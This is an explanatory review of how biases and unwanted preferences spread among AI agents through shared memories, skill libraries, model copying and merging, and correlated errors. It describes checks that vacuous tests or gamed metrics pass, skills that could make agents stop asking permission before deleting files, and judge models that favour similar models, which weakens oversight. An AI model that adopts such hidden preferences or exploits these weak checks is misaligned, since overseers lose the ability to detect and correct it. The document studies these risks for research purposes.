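*From Procedural Skills to Strategy Genes* (2026) describes a Gene's strategy field as a short ordered list that includes things to avoid, so the Gene has an explicit place for preferences. A third record, the EvolutionEvent, logs what the agent intended, which Genes it used and what happened.

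Before an agent saves a solution, it runs the Gene's validation commands, all of which must pass. For safety, the specification allows only commands that start with `node`, `npm` or `npx`, forbids chaining them, and limits each to 180 seconds. An agent may broadcast a Capsule to others if the Capsule has an outcome score of at least 0.7, has worked at least twice in a row, and changes no more than 5 files and 200 lines.

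EvoMap then ranks each published record by a score called the GDI, which combines intrinsic quality (I), usage (U), social signals such as votes (S) and freshness (F):

GDI = 0.35·I + 0.30·U + 0.20·S + 0.15·F

Suppose each component runs from 0 to 100. A new record with a quality of 80, a freshness of 100, no users and no votes scores 43, with 28 points from quality and 15 from freshness. *Behind EvoMap* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exchange makes a record visible to other agents at a score of 25, so this one would qualify before anyone had tried it.

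### Which preferences the checks could detect

These checks could detect a preference for sweeping changes, because a Capsule lists how many files and lines it affects. They could also detect a habit that breaks the tests. But a Gene might include advice to hide warnings, favour one company's service or delete old data without asking, and `npm test` would still pass unless someone had written a test for that behaviour.

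Votes and usage could expose such advice if agents noticed the harm and reported it, but an agent that completes its task has little reason to complain, and the agents that vote may share the preference. EvoMap also gives each record a content hash, a fingerprint computed from its contents. The hash reveals any later change to a Gene, but not a fault in the original. For longer written skills, the company describes a separate screening that includes pattern matching, a political filter and classification by Google's Gemini model. This screening could catch openly harmful instructions that no software test covers.

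In practice, the checks were weak. Ye and colleagues collected about 799,000 Genes and 792,000 Capsules over 47 days in early 2026. More than 84% of the approved records had passed only vacuous tests, such as a command that prints a line of text. The quality component relied on unverified figures that the publishing agents reported about themselves, such as how many lines they had changed. Other agents never used 98% of the records, so any bad preferences in those records did no harm but also could not be discovered through use.

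EvoMap reports that Genes work well when they are made from experience that a reliable test has confirmed. In *LongWoF-Bench* (2026), the company's researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt 778 tasks with feedback from a hidden test program. It solved 252, and the researchers turned each successful attempt into a Gene. Seven models then tried these 252 tasks and solved an average of 41.0% without help, 51.2% with a written skill and 62.9% with a Gene.

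However, each Gene came from a successful solution to the same task that the models were then given, so the experiment shows that notes from a solved task help other models solve it, but provides little evidence about new tasks. For nearly all the tasks that Opus failed, the researchers instead wrote Genes from reference material, and every model did 3.3 to 11.3 percentage points worse with these than with ordinary skills. They attribute this to the lack of tested experience, but acknowledge that the two groups contained different tasks. They did not measure in either comparison whether the Genes changed what the models preferred.

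### Memory Contagion

Liu (2026), in *Memory Contagion*, tested whether one evaluator's bias can affect later agents that the evaluator never scores. The experiment, published in June, had five steps:

1. A source agent writes four candidate answers to each of a set of open-ended questions.
2. A biased evaluator picks one answer per question, and an unbiased evaluator makes its own choice from the candidates.
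3. The two sets of chosen answers go into two separate memory stores.
4. A target agent answers new questions, reading five memories from one of the stores each time.
5. Liu compares the scores of the target's answers under the two stores. The distance between the two sets of scores, Γ, is zero if they are identical.

The biased evaluator's score is the answer's quality plus a bias term, E_biased = E_clean + α·b. For the length bias, b is how many standard deviations longer than average the answer is, and α was 1. An answer of quality 0.7 that is one standard deviation longer than average therefore scores 1.7 and beats an average-length answer of quality 0.9. The other bias was a preference for appeals to authority, such as "studies show".

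| Bias and target model | Memories | Γ |
|---|---|---|
| Length, DeepSeek V4-Chat | Merged without loss | 13.18 |
| Length, DeepSeek V4-Chat | Summarised by a language model | 2.03 |
| Length, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Merged without loss | 0.00 |
| Length, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Merged without loss | 0.00 |
| Authority, 15 controlled runs | Merged without loss | 0.00 |

Length bias spread in the oldest model even when the store preserved every memory perfectly, so faulty summaries were not the cause. Summarising reduced the effect by about 84%, presumably because it shortened the long answers. When Liu mixed biased and clean memories, the effect was detectable with 20% biased memories, the smallest share in that test (Γ = 1.2), and grew to Γ = 9.7 with 100%.

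Liu concludes that the bias travels mainly in the content of the memories. One test measured the contribution of content by having the target agent read memories drawn at random from the biased store. Another measured the contribution of retrieval by having a language model rewrite the memories in neutral terms before the agent searched them in the normal way. The two contributions were roughly equal, with content slightly larger. A separate result supports Liu's conclusion better, since rewriting the memories reduced the total effect from 6.82 to 0.70. But that result is hard to reconcile with a large contribution from retrieval, because the retrieval test also used rewritten memories and normal retrieval.

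The zeros also need careful interpretation. An exact zero means that the target's scores were the same whichever store it read, which is surprising if the stores differed. Liu set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to 0 for all generation. At that setting a model gives nearly the same answer each time, so the biased evaluator may have had four almost identical candidates to choose from. Liu also reports that in the authority runs all the candidates scored similarly, however many appeals to authority they contained. The authority bias may have failed to spread because it hardly entered the store. Liu saw the bias spread in one earlier run but could not replicate that result.

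Even for length, the biased memories averaged 298 words and the clean ones 290. The unit of Γ is also unclear, because Liu defines the scores as running from 0 to 1, and such scores cannot differ by 13. The study is reasonable evidence that an evaluator's preference can pass through a memory store to one older model, but weak evidence that newer models are immune.

### False beliefs and faulty lessons

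A memory can also mislead an agent when no evaluator is biased and nobody attacks the store. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, left thirteen copies of a coding agent on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with blocks to move and no assigned task. Every hour the agent lost its conversation but kept its notes. The researchers then gave it specific goals and erased selected knowledge from the notes:

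| Erased from the notes | Effect |
|---|---|
| The false belief that blocks must be thrown onto a tower because placing them is unreliable | The agent builds taller towers |
| How to make more blocks by throwing a rock | The agent builds two towers instead of six |
| How to throw a block higher by jumping first | A throw onto a high peak takes 19 minutes instead of one, but the agent gets more objects onto the peak |

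In the last result, the agent's belief was true. It knew a good way to throw and evidently preferred throwing even when carrying objects up and placing them would have worked better. A written skill can thus make an agent prefer to use that skill. Cloos and colleagues chose these three agents for closer study and ran each test five times, so the results show what can happen but not how often. The researchers suggest that agents might correct one another's false beliefs by sharing notes, but they did not test this.

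In *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how much ordinary mistakes reduce the benefit of learning from experience. Agents learned written skills from tasks to which the researchers had added one of four faults: irrelevant text in the instructions, misleading files, gaps in the record of what the agent did, or an outcome paired with the wrong attempt. The researchers then tested the skills on new, fault-free tasks. Learning without faults improved average scores by 2.6 to 6.5 percentage points, depending on the method and model. When there was a fault during learning, agents kept only 25.5% to 42.1% of that gain.

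Pairing an outcome with the wrong attempt can reverse a lesson. If the coding agent's small fix is given the failing grade that belongs to its sweeping patch, the writer of the lesson may conclude that small fixes are dangerous. Yu and colleagues closely examined two learning methods and found that this fault affected only 21% of the learner's inputs in one and 15% in the other.

Their case studies also include lessons that mixed sound advice with unsupported corrections. An invented example is the rule "Check for existing formulas, and fill in every total yourself." The first half is useful, but the second may destroy a working spreadsheet. A person can delete either half, but the learning methods validate an update as a whole, so the score gives little indication of which half to delete. Deleting the whole rule also removes the useful advice. In one real case, an agent that had learned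 from faulty experience misread rows that were already filled in and overwrote the formula for a total, turning a correct solution into a failure.

An agent can also learn different rules with little change in its test scores, so checking only the scores would miss the difference. For one method, skills learned from wrongly paired outcomes had a similarity of 0.783 to normally learned skills, compared with 0.901 among the normally learned skills themselves. The test scores were almost the same, at 89.2 and 88.3.

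### A store that fills with its own errors

If an agent writes its answers into the store it reads from, an error can produce more errors. Let f be the share of false records among n, and g the probability that the agent's next record is false. Each new record then changes the false share by about

(g − f)/n

If 30% of the records are false, the share of false records rises when the agent writes a false record 50% of the time and falls when it does so only 10% of the time. This probability, g, increases when the agent retrieves more false records, so a rise or fall in the share tends to reinforce itself.

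Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, ran such a store 220 times, starting with 90% false records. They never deleted anything, so the proportion of false records could change only as new records were added. Only 3.6% of the runs ended with a false share between about 31% and 51%, compared with the 20.6% expected if outcomes were evenly spread. In most of the others, false records either became a small minority or took over almost completely, so hardly any individual store ended near the average false share.

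Two obvious remedies had little success. A gate that admitted only consistent records made matters worse. Most records in the store were false, so the gate favoured false ones, and their share rose to 99.3% with every model. Labelling records with their source helped only if the labels indicated which records were true. Chen and colleagues also found that the timing of verified records mattered more than their number.

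These experiments used factual questions and mostly retrieved records at random. Ranking records by similarity instead changed the share of memory stores that errors took over by 50 percentage points, so the results may not carry over to ordinary memory systems. When every retrieved record was false, models copied the error 71% of the time for facts they knew poorly and 41% for facts they knew well. A preference for one coding style is neither true nor false, so models may copy it at least as readily as a poorly known fact.

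### Sharing between users

Agents serving different users often have useful experience that the others lack, but their users want different things. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ShareMem, a system that shares procedures and keeps preferences private. For example, a shared memory might contain advice to look up the user's naming convention before writing code. The agent then finds that convention in its own user's memory and has no access to other users' preferences.

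Each agent first condenses its experience into its own collection of lessons. Only the changes to that collection go to the shared store, where a language model can add, replace or remove entries. When an agent starts a task, it retrieves up to five lessons in total from its own collection and the shared store, taking those from the same website or field first.

Hu and colleagues tested the system on recorded web tasks, for which they assigned human demonstrations to 20 simulated users. Sharing helped most when a user had no experience of the website in question:

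| Share of experience from the same website already in the user's own memory | Gain from sharing |
|---|---|
| 0% | +4.10 points |
| 50% | +1.30 points |
| 99% | −0.13 points |

The gain is in the share of steps for which the agent chose both the right element on the page and the right action.

The benefit of sharing also depended on the quality of the source. When Hu and colleagues replaced the human demonstrations with agents' own attempts, performance fell by 5.90 points with sharing and by 1.53 points without it. The difference between these losses is larger than the original gain of 4.10 points, so sharing poor experience was no better than not sharing. The smaller loss without sharing does not show that private memory resists errors better, because under this assignment the private memories contained nothing about the website.

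In another test, agents started with empty memories and stored only attempts that scored above a quality threshold. Raising the threshold kept out poor attempts but left agents with less guidance, and ShareMem did best at an intermediate threshold.

Hu and colleagues also tried giving agents other users' preferences, labelled with their source and described as mere hints. On a coding benchmark, Gemma 4 scored 50.1 with this version, compared with 57.6 with ShareMem, and Qwen 3.6 scored 67.4, compared with 69.3. Agents sometimes applied another user's preference despite having the label, the current user's identity and an explicit instruction not to. Restricting what agents could retrieve was therefore safer than relying on them to ignore what they had read.

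### Gating new skills before use

ShareMem's agents could replace or remove lessons after storing them. A gate instead tests each new skill before any agent can read it. Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, compared an agent that kept every skill it wrote with one whose skills had to pass two gates:

1. Each skill must have the right format, must not lower the agent's success rate on 14 held-out tasks, and must pass a language model's review for invented facts, contradictions and unsafe advice.
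2. Of the skills that pass, the system adds the one that most improves joint performance, then the next, and stops when no remaining skill helps.

The second gate is necessary because two good skills can conflict. "Commit after every change" and "Commit only when all tests pass" may each work well alone, but an agent that reads both may not know whether to commit a change that fails a test.

The agents worked through 50 command-line tasks five times. With only three hand-written skills, the agent solved 46% of them.

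| Round | Without gates | Skills | With gates | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 35 | 52% | 5 |
| 2 | 60% | 68 | 58% | 15 |
| 3 | 62% | 105 | 62% | 25 |
| 4 | 52% | 141 | 68% | 30 |
| 5 | 50% | 179 | 72% | 37 |

Testing on held-out tasks contributed most to this result. Without it, the final score was 62% instead of 72%. The score was 64% without the second gate, 68% without the language model's review and 70% without the format check.

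Shang and colleagues argue that contamination is irreversible once a bad skill enters the collection, because an agent reads its existing skills while it writes new ones. In one case, a faulty skill for resolving conflicts in version control led to two more skills with the same fault, and deleting the original left both in place. Removing eight harmful source skills from the ungated agent's final collection raised its score only from 50% to 52%. Removing all their descendants as well raised it to about 57%, still below the earlier peak of 62%. An operator who had saved the collection from round 3 could restore it, so "irreversible" is too strong, but restoring it would also discard every good skill from later rounds.

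The gates reject some harmless skills, which may be why the gated agent was slightly behind in round 2. They also take computing time, because each held-out test runs the agent, which is a language model. Shang and colleagues nevertheless describe the gates as needing little computation and count the held-out tests as requiring no language-model calls. If the second gate tries 14 combinations, with three attempts at each of the 14 held-out tasks, it needs 588 task runs in one round. Afterwards, the smaller collection saves about a fifth of the tokens per task, so the gates reduce total computation only for an agent that does a lot of work.

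The size of the benefit is uncertain. The agents were scored on the same 50 tasks they were learning from, and the confidence intervals are about 30 percentage points wide. On a separate set of 200 command-line problems, the gated skills scored 69.0% and the ungated ones 65.5%, a much smaller difference.

The gates also mostly select skills that help the agent succeed at tasks. The language model's review might catch a skill that recommends something unsafe, but a skill that makes the agent favour one supplier or stop asking for permission could pass if it solved the held-out tasks. To detect such preferences, the operator would have to include tasks where they lower the score.

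### Text compared with parameters

A person can find the sentence "Do not rewrite modules" in a memory store and delete it, whereas no single parameter in a merged model corresponds to that rule. Reading the memories is less effective for finding preferences that no sentence states. Liu's memories could spread a bias toward long answers without any of them recommending long answers, so a reviewer would have needed to compare the lengths of many memories to notice the bias.

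Text is also easier to trace, if someone keeps records. EvoMap's format links each Capsule to its Gene and each EvolutionEvent to its predecessor, but Ye and colleagues found only 95 EvolutionEvents in a snapshot with about 1.6 million Genes and Capsules. Shang and colleagues note that existing skill libraries do not record which skills an agent was reading when it wrote a new one, so nobody can find all the descendants of a bad skill.

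Written lessons, unlike parameters, can also move between models with different architectures. Shang and colleagues gave the 37 gated skills to four models that hadn't helped write them. On 25 new tasks, the gain ranged from 8 percentage points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 16 for Qwen3.6. In *LongWoF-Bench*, the advantage of Genes over ordinary skills ranged from 8.7 points for a small Gemini model to 15.5 for Claude Opus, which had produced the experience. The same text can therefore help some models more than others, and a preference in it may also affect some models more strongly. A safety test with one model doesn't establish that a memory is safe for every agent that can access the store.

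Averaging can cancel opposite changes to a parameter, but two contradictory rules both stay in the store unchanged, and an agent may retrieve either or both. A rule written by a minority of agents therefore isn't weakened just because most agents wrote something different, although a system that merges similar entries may delete it.

Deleting a rule from the store works immediately for agents that read it there, but it doesn't remove copies they have already saved elsewhere. If a developer has already trained another model on the store, or on the answers of agents that read from it, that model's parameters may still hold the preference after the rule is deleted.

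## How an inherited error spreads through a population

When one agent picks up a bias, the bias may fade as the population shares what it has learned, or it may spread to every member. The outcome can depend on whether the agents average their knowledge or copy it.

### Averaging and copying

Suppose bias is proportional to an agent's parameters, and one agent in a population of 100 has a bias of 1 while the other 99 have a bias of 0. If all 100 adopt the unweighted average of their parameters, each ends with a bias of 0.01. If they all copy the biased agent, each ends with a bias of 1. The total bias across the population stays at 1 under averaging and rises to 100 under copying.

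Copying can also spread a trait by luck. If every agent copies a randomly chosen member in each round, the whole population eventually descends from one of the original agents. The biased agent has a 1% chance of being that ancestor, so the expected bias is still 0.01, but each population ends up either completely biased or free of bias. In a population of n agents, the chance that two randomly chosen members differ is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each round, so with 100 agents it halves in about 69 rounds. Biologists call this process genetic drift. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) applies the same mathematics to models that train on samples of an earlier model's output.

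The simple sum is misleading when behaviour does not change in proportion to the parameters. For example, merging a broadly misaligned adapter in equal parts with a benign one left only 1% of the misalignment. Suppose biased agents have a bias of 1, the others have a bias of 0, and an agent misbehaves only if its bias exceeds 0.3. If one agent in 100 is biased, the average is 0.01 and none of them misbehaves after averaging. If 40 are biased, the average is 0.4 and all 100 misbehave, including the 60 that previously behaved well.

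### Copying the best performer

Engineers usually choose which agent to copy by its score. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) introduced a procedure that does this during training:

1. Train a population of networks in parallel, each with its own weights and hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of each training step.
2. Regularly compare the networks' performance.
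3. If a network is doing badly, replace its weights and hyperparameters with those of a better one.
4. Change the copied hyperparameters at random and continue training.

The random change does not touch the copied weights, so the network starts with every trait they contain. Here are four invented coding agents:

| Agent | Tests passed | Asks before deleting files |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | No |
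| B | 80% | Yes |
| C | 79% | Yes |
| D | 75% | Yes |

If B, C and D copy A, the average score rises from 79% to 82%, and no agent asks before deleting files any more. A may have scored higher because not asking saved time, or not asking may have had nothing to do with its score. The population loses the habit of asking in either case, and would also lose it if A's two-point lead over B were just luck in that round of tests.

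Copying the current leader can even harm the skill that engineers are selecting for. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) notes that population based training is greedy and may lead to low performance later. Good hand-tuned training keeps the learning rate high for a long time before lowering it. A network that lowers the rate early may score better at that moment and be copied across the population, which then ends up performing worse than a single well-tuned run.

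### Genetic hitchhiking

Maynard Smith and Haigh described a similar effect in genes in *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene* (1974). A mutation that gives its carriers a reproductive advantage first appears on one chromosome. As its carriers multiply, they also spread the gene variants near it on that chromosome, even if those variants are useless. Recombination, the exchange of pieces between chromosomes, can separate the mutation from its neighbours.

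Let c be the chance of recombination between the two positions in each generation, and N the population size. A neutral variant that was absent from the original chromosome then keeps roughly (c/s)·ln N of its former frequency, as long as this share is small. For a population of one million and an advantage of 10%, Maynard Smith and Haigh calculated the exact shares:

| Chance of recombination per generation | Share of former frequency kept |
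|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 13% |
| 1 in 200 | 51% |

Hitchhiking matters only when the recombination rate, c, is much smaller than the selective advantage, as Charlesworth (2008) explains in *A hitch-hiking guide to the genome*. Bacteria that don't recombine are the closest match to copied agents, because copying all of a model's parameters also sets c to zero. Hitchhiking may remove variation across entire chromosomes in these bacteria, according to *The classical hitchhiking model with continuous mutational pressure and purifying selection*.

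The analogy fails in several ways. Distance along a chromosome indicates how easily recombination can separate two genes, but the parameters behind a skill and a trait have no comparable distance. The same parameters may produce both, in which case shuffling could not separate them. Genes also pass on whole, whereas averaged parameters blend. Gilestro compares averaging with Fleeming Jenkin's objection to Darwin that if children were blends of their parents, each cross would halve a rare variant, leaving less than 1% of it after seven crosses. Finally, unlike natural selection, developers can add the trait to the score, change it by further training, or restore a saved copy of an agent that had it.

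### Measuring the effect of selection

The Price equation, published in 1970, describes how selection changes the average level of a trait. Let z be a member's trait, ω its number of descendants divided by the population's average, and Δz the difference between its descendants' trait and its own. The average trait then changes by

Cov(ω, z) + mean(ω·Δz)

In the population of 100, copying the biased agent gives it ω = 100 and every other agent ω = 0. The covariance is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, which accounts for the whole rise in the average trait from 0.01 to 1. Under averaging, every agent has ω = 1, so the covariance is zero. The biased agent's trait falls by 0.99 and each of the other 99 rises by 0.01, so the average stays at 0.01.

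Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, applied this equation within the training of a single model, treating its possible answers as the population. They gave a language model with half a billion parameters multiple-choice arithmetic problems with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D", and rewarded only correct answers. After 100 training updates, models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. The equation closely tracked this change, which is some evidence that the team's sampling methods were sound. But the equation is true by definition, so the match doesn't explain why following hints was correlated with reward.

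In this experiment, following hints probably also helped the model earn reward, rather than just being inherited alongside useful skills. A small model that often gets its sums wrong can earn more reward by trusting a hint that is right half the time. The habit became a fault when the hints stopped being reliable. Copying a high-scoring agent carries the same risk, because the copy inherits shortcuts that worked in the test along with the real skill.

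*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that training a single model is more like an organism's development than evolution. In this account, selection acts on finished models, which developers copy, modify, deploy or abandon based on their overall performance. A developer who keeps a model for its performance also keeps any traits unrelated to that performance.

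### What real model families inherit

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examines 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a public site where developers share models. Many models' pages name the model they were built from, so the researchers could draw family trees. One base model from IBM had 146 descendants over five generations, and some lineages reached nearly 40 generations.

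Between the pages of parent and child models, the licence changed in 15% of 320,065 cases and the listed task in 23%. Both kinds of change had a strong direction. Licences often lost restrictions, sometimes apparently in breach of the parent's terms, and models that listed many languages had descendants that listed only English. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern, so developers seem to be changing models in similar ways.

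Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative model's documentation was on average about half as long as its parent's, and that around 30% of derivative models had pages whose wording indicated automatic generation. A warning about a known fault could therefore disappear from the page while the fault stayed in the weights. But they examined only the pages, so their figures don't measure how often faults or values were inherited. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found that derivative models kept an average of 98.2% of their parents' configuration entries across about 151,000 pairs, but this doesn't measure the inheritance of faults or values either.

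*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model still predicts its parent's training examples unusually well, so researchers can infer its ancestry without seeing any weights. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 16,977 models flagged as vulnerable and found that developers had built 419 other models on 136 of them, including 50 on a single one. However, only 57 of the 3,765 flagged models with a named parent had a parent that was also flagged, so inheritance from a flagged parent could explain few of the known cases.

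Models also inherit biases from their base model. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes an experiment that swapped the instruction data of two base models, OLMo and T5. After the swap, most OLMo-based models still leaned one way on tests of cognitive bias and most T5-based models leaned the other, so the base model mattered more than the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning can also add biases. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), a fine-tuned OLMo model was substantially more biased than its base when asked to make random choices. Biases that survived a rewording of the question were more likely to come from the base, while those that didn't survive more often came from fine-tuning.

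*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) gives the most direct evidence that models inherit values. Reward models built on Meta's Llama favoured words related to agency, such as achievement and independence, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words related to communion, meaning warmth and ties to others. The researchers traced both preferences to the base models. A developer who uses such a reward model to train a new agent may pass the preference on to that agent.

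### Monoculture and shared mistakes

Agents that inherit the same fault will tend to fail on the same cases. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) develops a theory of what happens when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. Suppose two firms are hiring, and the best applicant will accept an offer from either. If they share an algorithm that overlooks her 20% of the time, both firms miss her 20% of the time. If each firm instead uses its own method and overlooks her 30% of the time, independently of the other, both miss her only 9% of the time. The two firms together are therefore more likely to miss her with the shared algorithm, even though it is more accurate than either firm's own method.

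Peng and Garg disputed this theory in 2024, arguing that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because those who receive offers have more to choose from and firms still hire a similar number of people. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on how much monoculture can reduce welfare in one model of a hiring market and concludes that it poses no grave risk there. The paper leaves open how harmful monoculture is in other models.

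*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Across 71 models in one dataset, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Shared ancestry explains only part of this agreement. In the larger dataset, two models of average accuracy with different developers and architectures gave the same wrong answer on about 40% of the questions that both got wrong. Sharing a developer added 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture added another 8. More accurate models also agreed more often, even with no known connection. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so independent models would probably agree more often than if they chose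 at random. Undisclosed ancestry may also matter, since a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a link.

Kim and colleagues also had language models rank real CVs for firms that each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. Even when 20 firms each picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if each firm had picked applicants independently at random. But all the firms used the same job description, so they may have had good reasons to reject some of these applicants.

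### Why voting and review help less

*Odds Law* (2026) proves that a majority vote can still fail on a fixed share of questions, however many agents take part. Suppose each agent is right 90% of the time on ordinary questions and 30% of the time on trick questions, and a fifth of the questions are trick questions. With enough agents, the majority is right on nearly every ordinary question and wrong on nearly every trick question, so its accuracy approaches 80%, barely above a single agent's 78%. If shared weaknesses never push agents' accuracy below 50% on any question, the vote still approaches perfect accuracy, but more slowly.

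Tests on current models found little benefit from voting. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591, so by the formula for panels of judges, 30 answers from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones. Errors were not detectably more correlated between models from the same family than between models from different families. This is evidence that shared ancestry alone does not explain the correlation, since unrelated developers also train on similar text.

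*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to voting, since the vote included weaker models and an operator needs an answer key to know which model is best.

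One remedy is to give each family of related agents a single vote. Suppose five related agents and two unrelated ones vote on a patch, and the five share a mistaken belief that it is safe. An ordinary vote approves the patch five to two, but a vote by family rejects it two to one. *Hidden Clones* (2026) shows mathematically that voting by family can help when families differ in size and each is right more often than not. Voting by family makes the result worse when the large family is right and the two outsiders are wrong.

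Review by another agent has a similar weakness. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models are after allowing for the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For example, two models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly would agree on 82% of them if their errors were independent. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.5. The researchers' version uses the probabilities models give to each answer and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement.

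They then had nine judge models mark other models' answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67%, although on the multiple-choice version of the questions the Llama model scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%. Models also learned less from the labels of models similar to them. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. These are correlations, and Goel and colleagues point out that proving causation would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable, which nobody has yet found a way to do.

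All these tests used questions with a correct answer or a human rating. Shared values are harder to detect because a reviewer with the same preference may find nothing to correct. For example, a Llama-based reviewer that favours agency would probably not flag the same preference in a Llama-based agent.

### Spreading corrections and paying for diversity

Copying spreads corrections as effectively as it spreads errors. If one agent in 100 has learned to ask before deleting files, copying that agent gives the habit to all of them, while averaging all 100 equally leaves each with 1% of the change. Gilestro likewise found that training a model on the average of its parents' outputs cancelled the benefit of having several parents. Methods that kept each parent's strongest contribution preserved it, and language models merged with those methods outperformed every parent.

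Corrections may spread more slowly than the original error. A fine-tuned model is a separate file, so repairing its base model doesn't fix models already fine-tuned from it until their developers apply the repair or repeat the fine-tuning. Agents that all call one central model receive any correction at once, along with any new error.

Once every agent has lost a habit, copying within the population cannot bring it back. An operator can guard against this by storing old versions of the agents. In every run of Gilestro's six-generation experiment, merging a model with its own ancestor gave better results than merging it with a contemporary. Adding real data to each generation's training also preserves variety. When most of the data come from earlier models, m real examples per generation keep about 2m/(2m + 1) of the original diversity, so one example keeps two thirds and ten keep 95%. Rare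 knowledge requires far more real examples. A fact that appears in one example in 10,000 needs about 10,000 real examples per generation for even a 63% chance of appearing at least once.

Keeping several different agents also takes more computation. When three agents vote, they are right 90% of the time if each is 90% accurate and they make identical errors, and 89.6% of the time if each is 80% accurate and their errors are independent. Diversity therefore almost makes up for the lower accuracy. Five agents with 80% accuracy and independent errors reach 94.2%, but they need five times the computation of one. Agents kept apart may also become harder to combine later. In Gilestro's experiments, lineages lost the ability to merge once they had learned conflicting conventions, but not when they had only drifted apart.

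## Transferring a skill without the values

To transfer an agent's skill without its preferences, an engineer has to know which parts of the agent hold each. Some simulated agents have separate networks for evaluation and behaviour. In language models, both depend on the same parameters, so engineers try to isolate the skill through arithmetic on those parameters, or to protect the receiving model's values while adding the skill.

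### Separate networks for evaluation and action

Ackley and Littman's agents live on a grid with food, predators and hiding places. Each agent has two networks, which Mitchell and Forrest (1993) describe in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*. The evaluation network uses the agent's surroundings and energy level to calculate a number for how good its situation is. The action network uses the same information to choose one of four directions to move. The genome sets the evaluation network's weights for life, but only the starting weights of the action network. *GAs in Scientific Models*, a set of university lecture notes, gives the genome's length as 336 bits, with 4 bits for each of 84 weights.

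An agent learns in four steps:

1. It rates its current situation with the evaluation network.
2. It compares this rating with the rating of its previous situation.
3. If the rating has risen, it adjusts the action network to make its last move more likely in similar situations. If the rating has fallen, it makes that move less likely.
4. It chooses its next move with the adjusted network.

If a step towards food raises the evaluation network's rating from 0.2 to 0.6, the agent becomes more likely to approach food. An agent whose evaluation network rated food as bad would learn from the same experience to avoid it. Agents that gather enough energy reproduce, either by copying their genome with mutations or by crossover with a neighbour. No outside score determines which agents reproduce. Their offspring inherit the starting weights and have to learn everything else themselves.

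Populations that both evolved and learned took the longest to die out. Those that only learned lasted almost as long, and those that only evolved died out much sooner.

The two inherited networks also came to affect each other. In early generations, the genes for rating food as good hardly varied across the population, because agents still had to learn to approach food and could do so only if they rated it highly. The genes for the starting action network varied more. Later the pattern reversed. The starting action network now made newborn agents approach food without learning, so the genes for rating food mattered less and began to vary. Ackley and Littman interpreted this as a Baldwin effect, in which a behaviour that individuals first had to learn becomes inherited. Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analysed the effect or measured its strength.

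The reversal matters for anyone who wants to copy the action network without the evaluation network. An agent from a late generation has a preference for food built into its action network. If an engineer gave that network to an agent with other goals, the agent would start by seeking food. Its own evaluation network could gradually train this habit out of it, but without further learning the habit would stay. The engineer also could not reliably infer the donor's evaluations from its behaviour, because two late agents might both approach food while rating it differently.

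### Subtracting an unwanted task vector

In a language model, an engineer can try to cancel a disposition by building a task vector for it and subtracting that vector:

θ_new = θ₀ + τ_skill − λτ_unwanted

Here τ_skill comes from the donor, and τ_unwanted comes from a copy of the base model fine-tuned to show the unwanted behaviour. *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma et al., 2025) describes subtraction as a way to remove undesirable skills or biases while preserving other behaviour. How much it preserves depends on how much the two vectors overlap.

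Suppose a model has three parameters. The first supports coding, the second makes the model reckless, and the third supports ordinary prose. The coding vector is (1.0, 0.6, 0.0). The vector for recklessness comes from different training data and is (0.3, 0.6, 0.4):

| λ | Coding | Recklessness | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.0 | −0.4 |

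Complete removal costs 30% of the coding change and also shifts a parameter that the coding training never touched.

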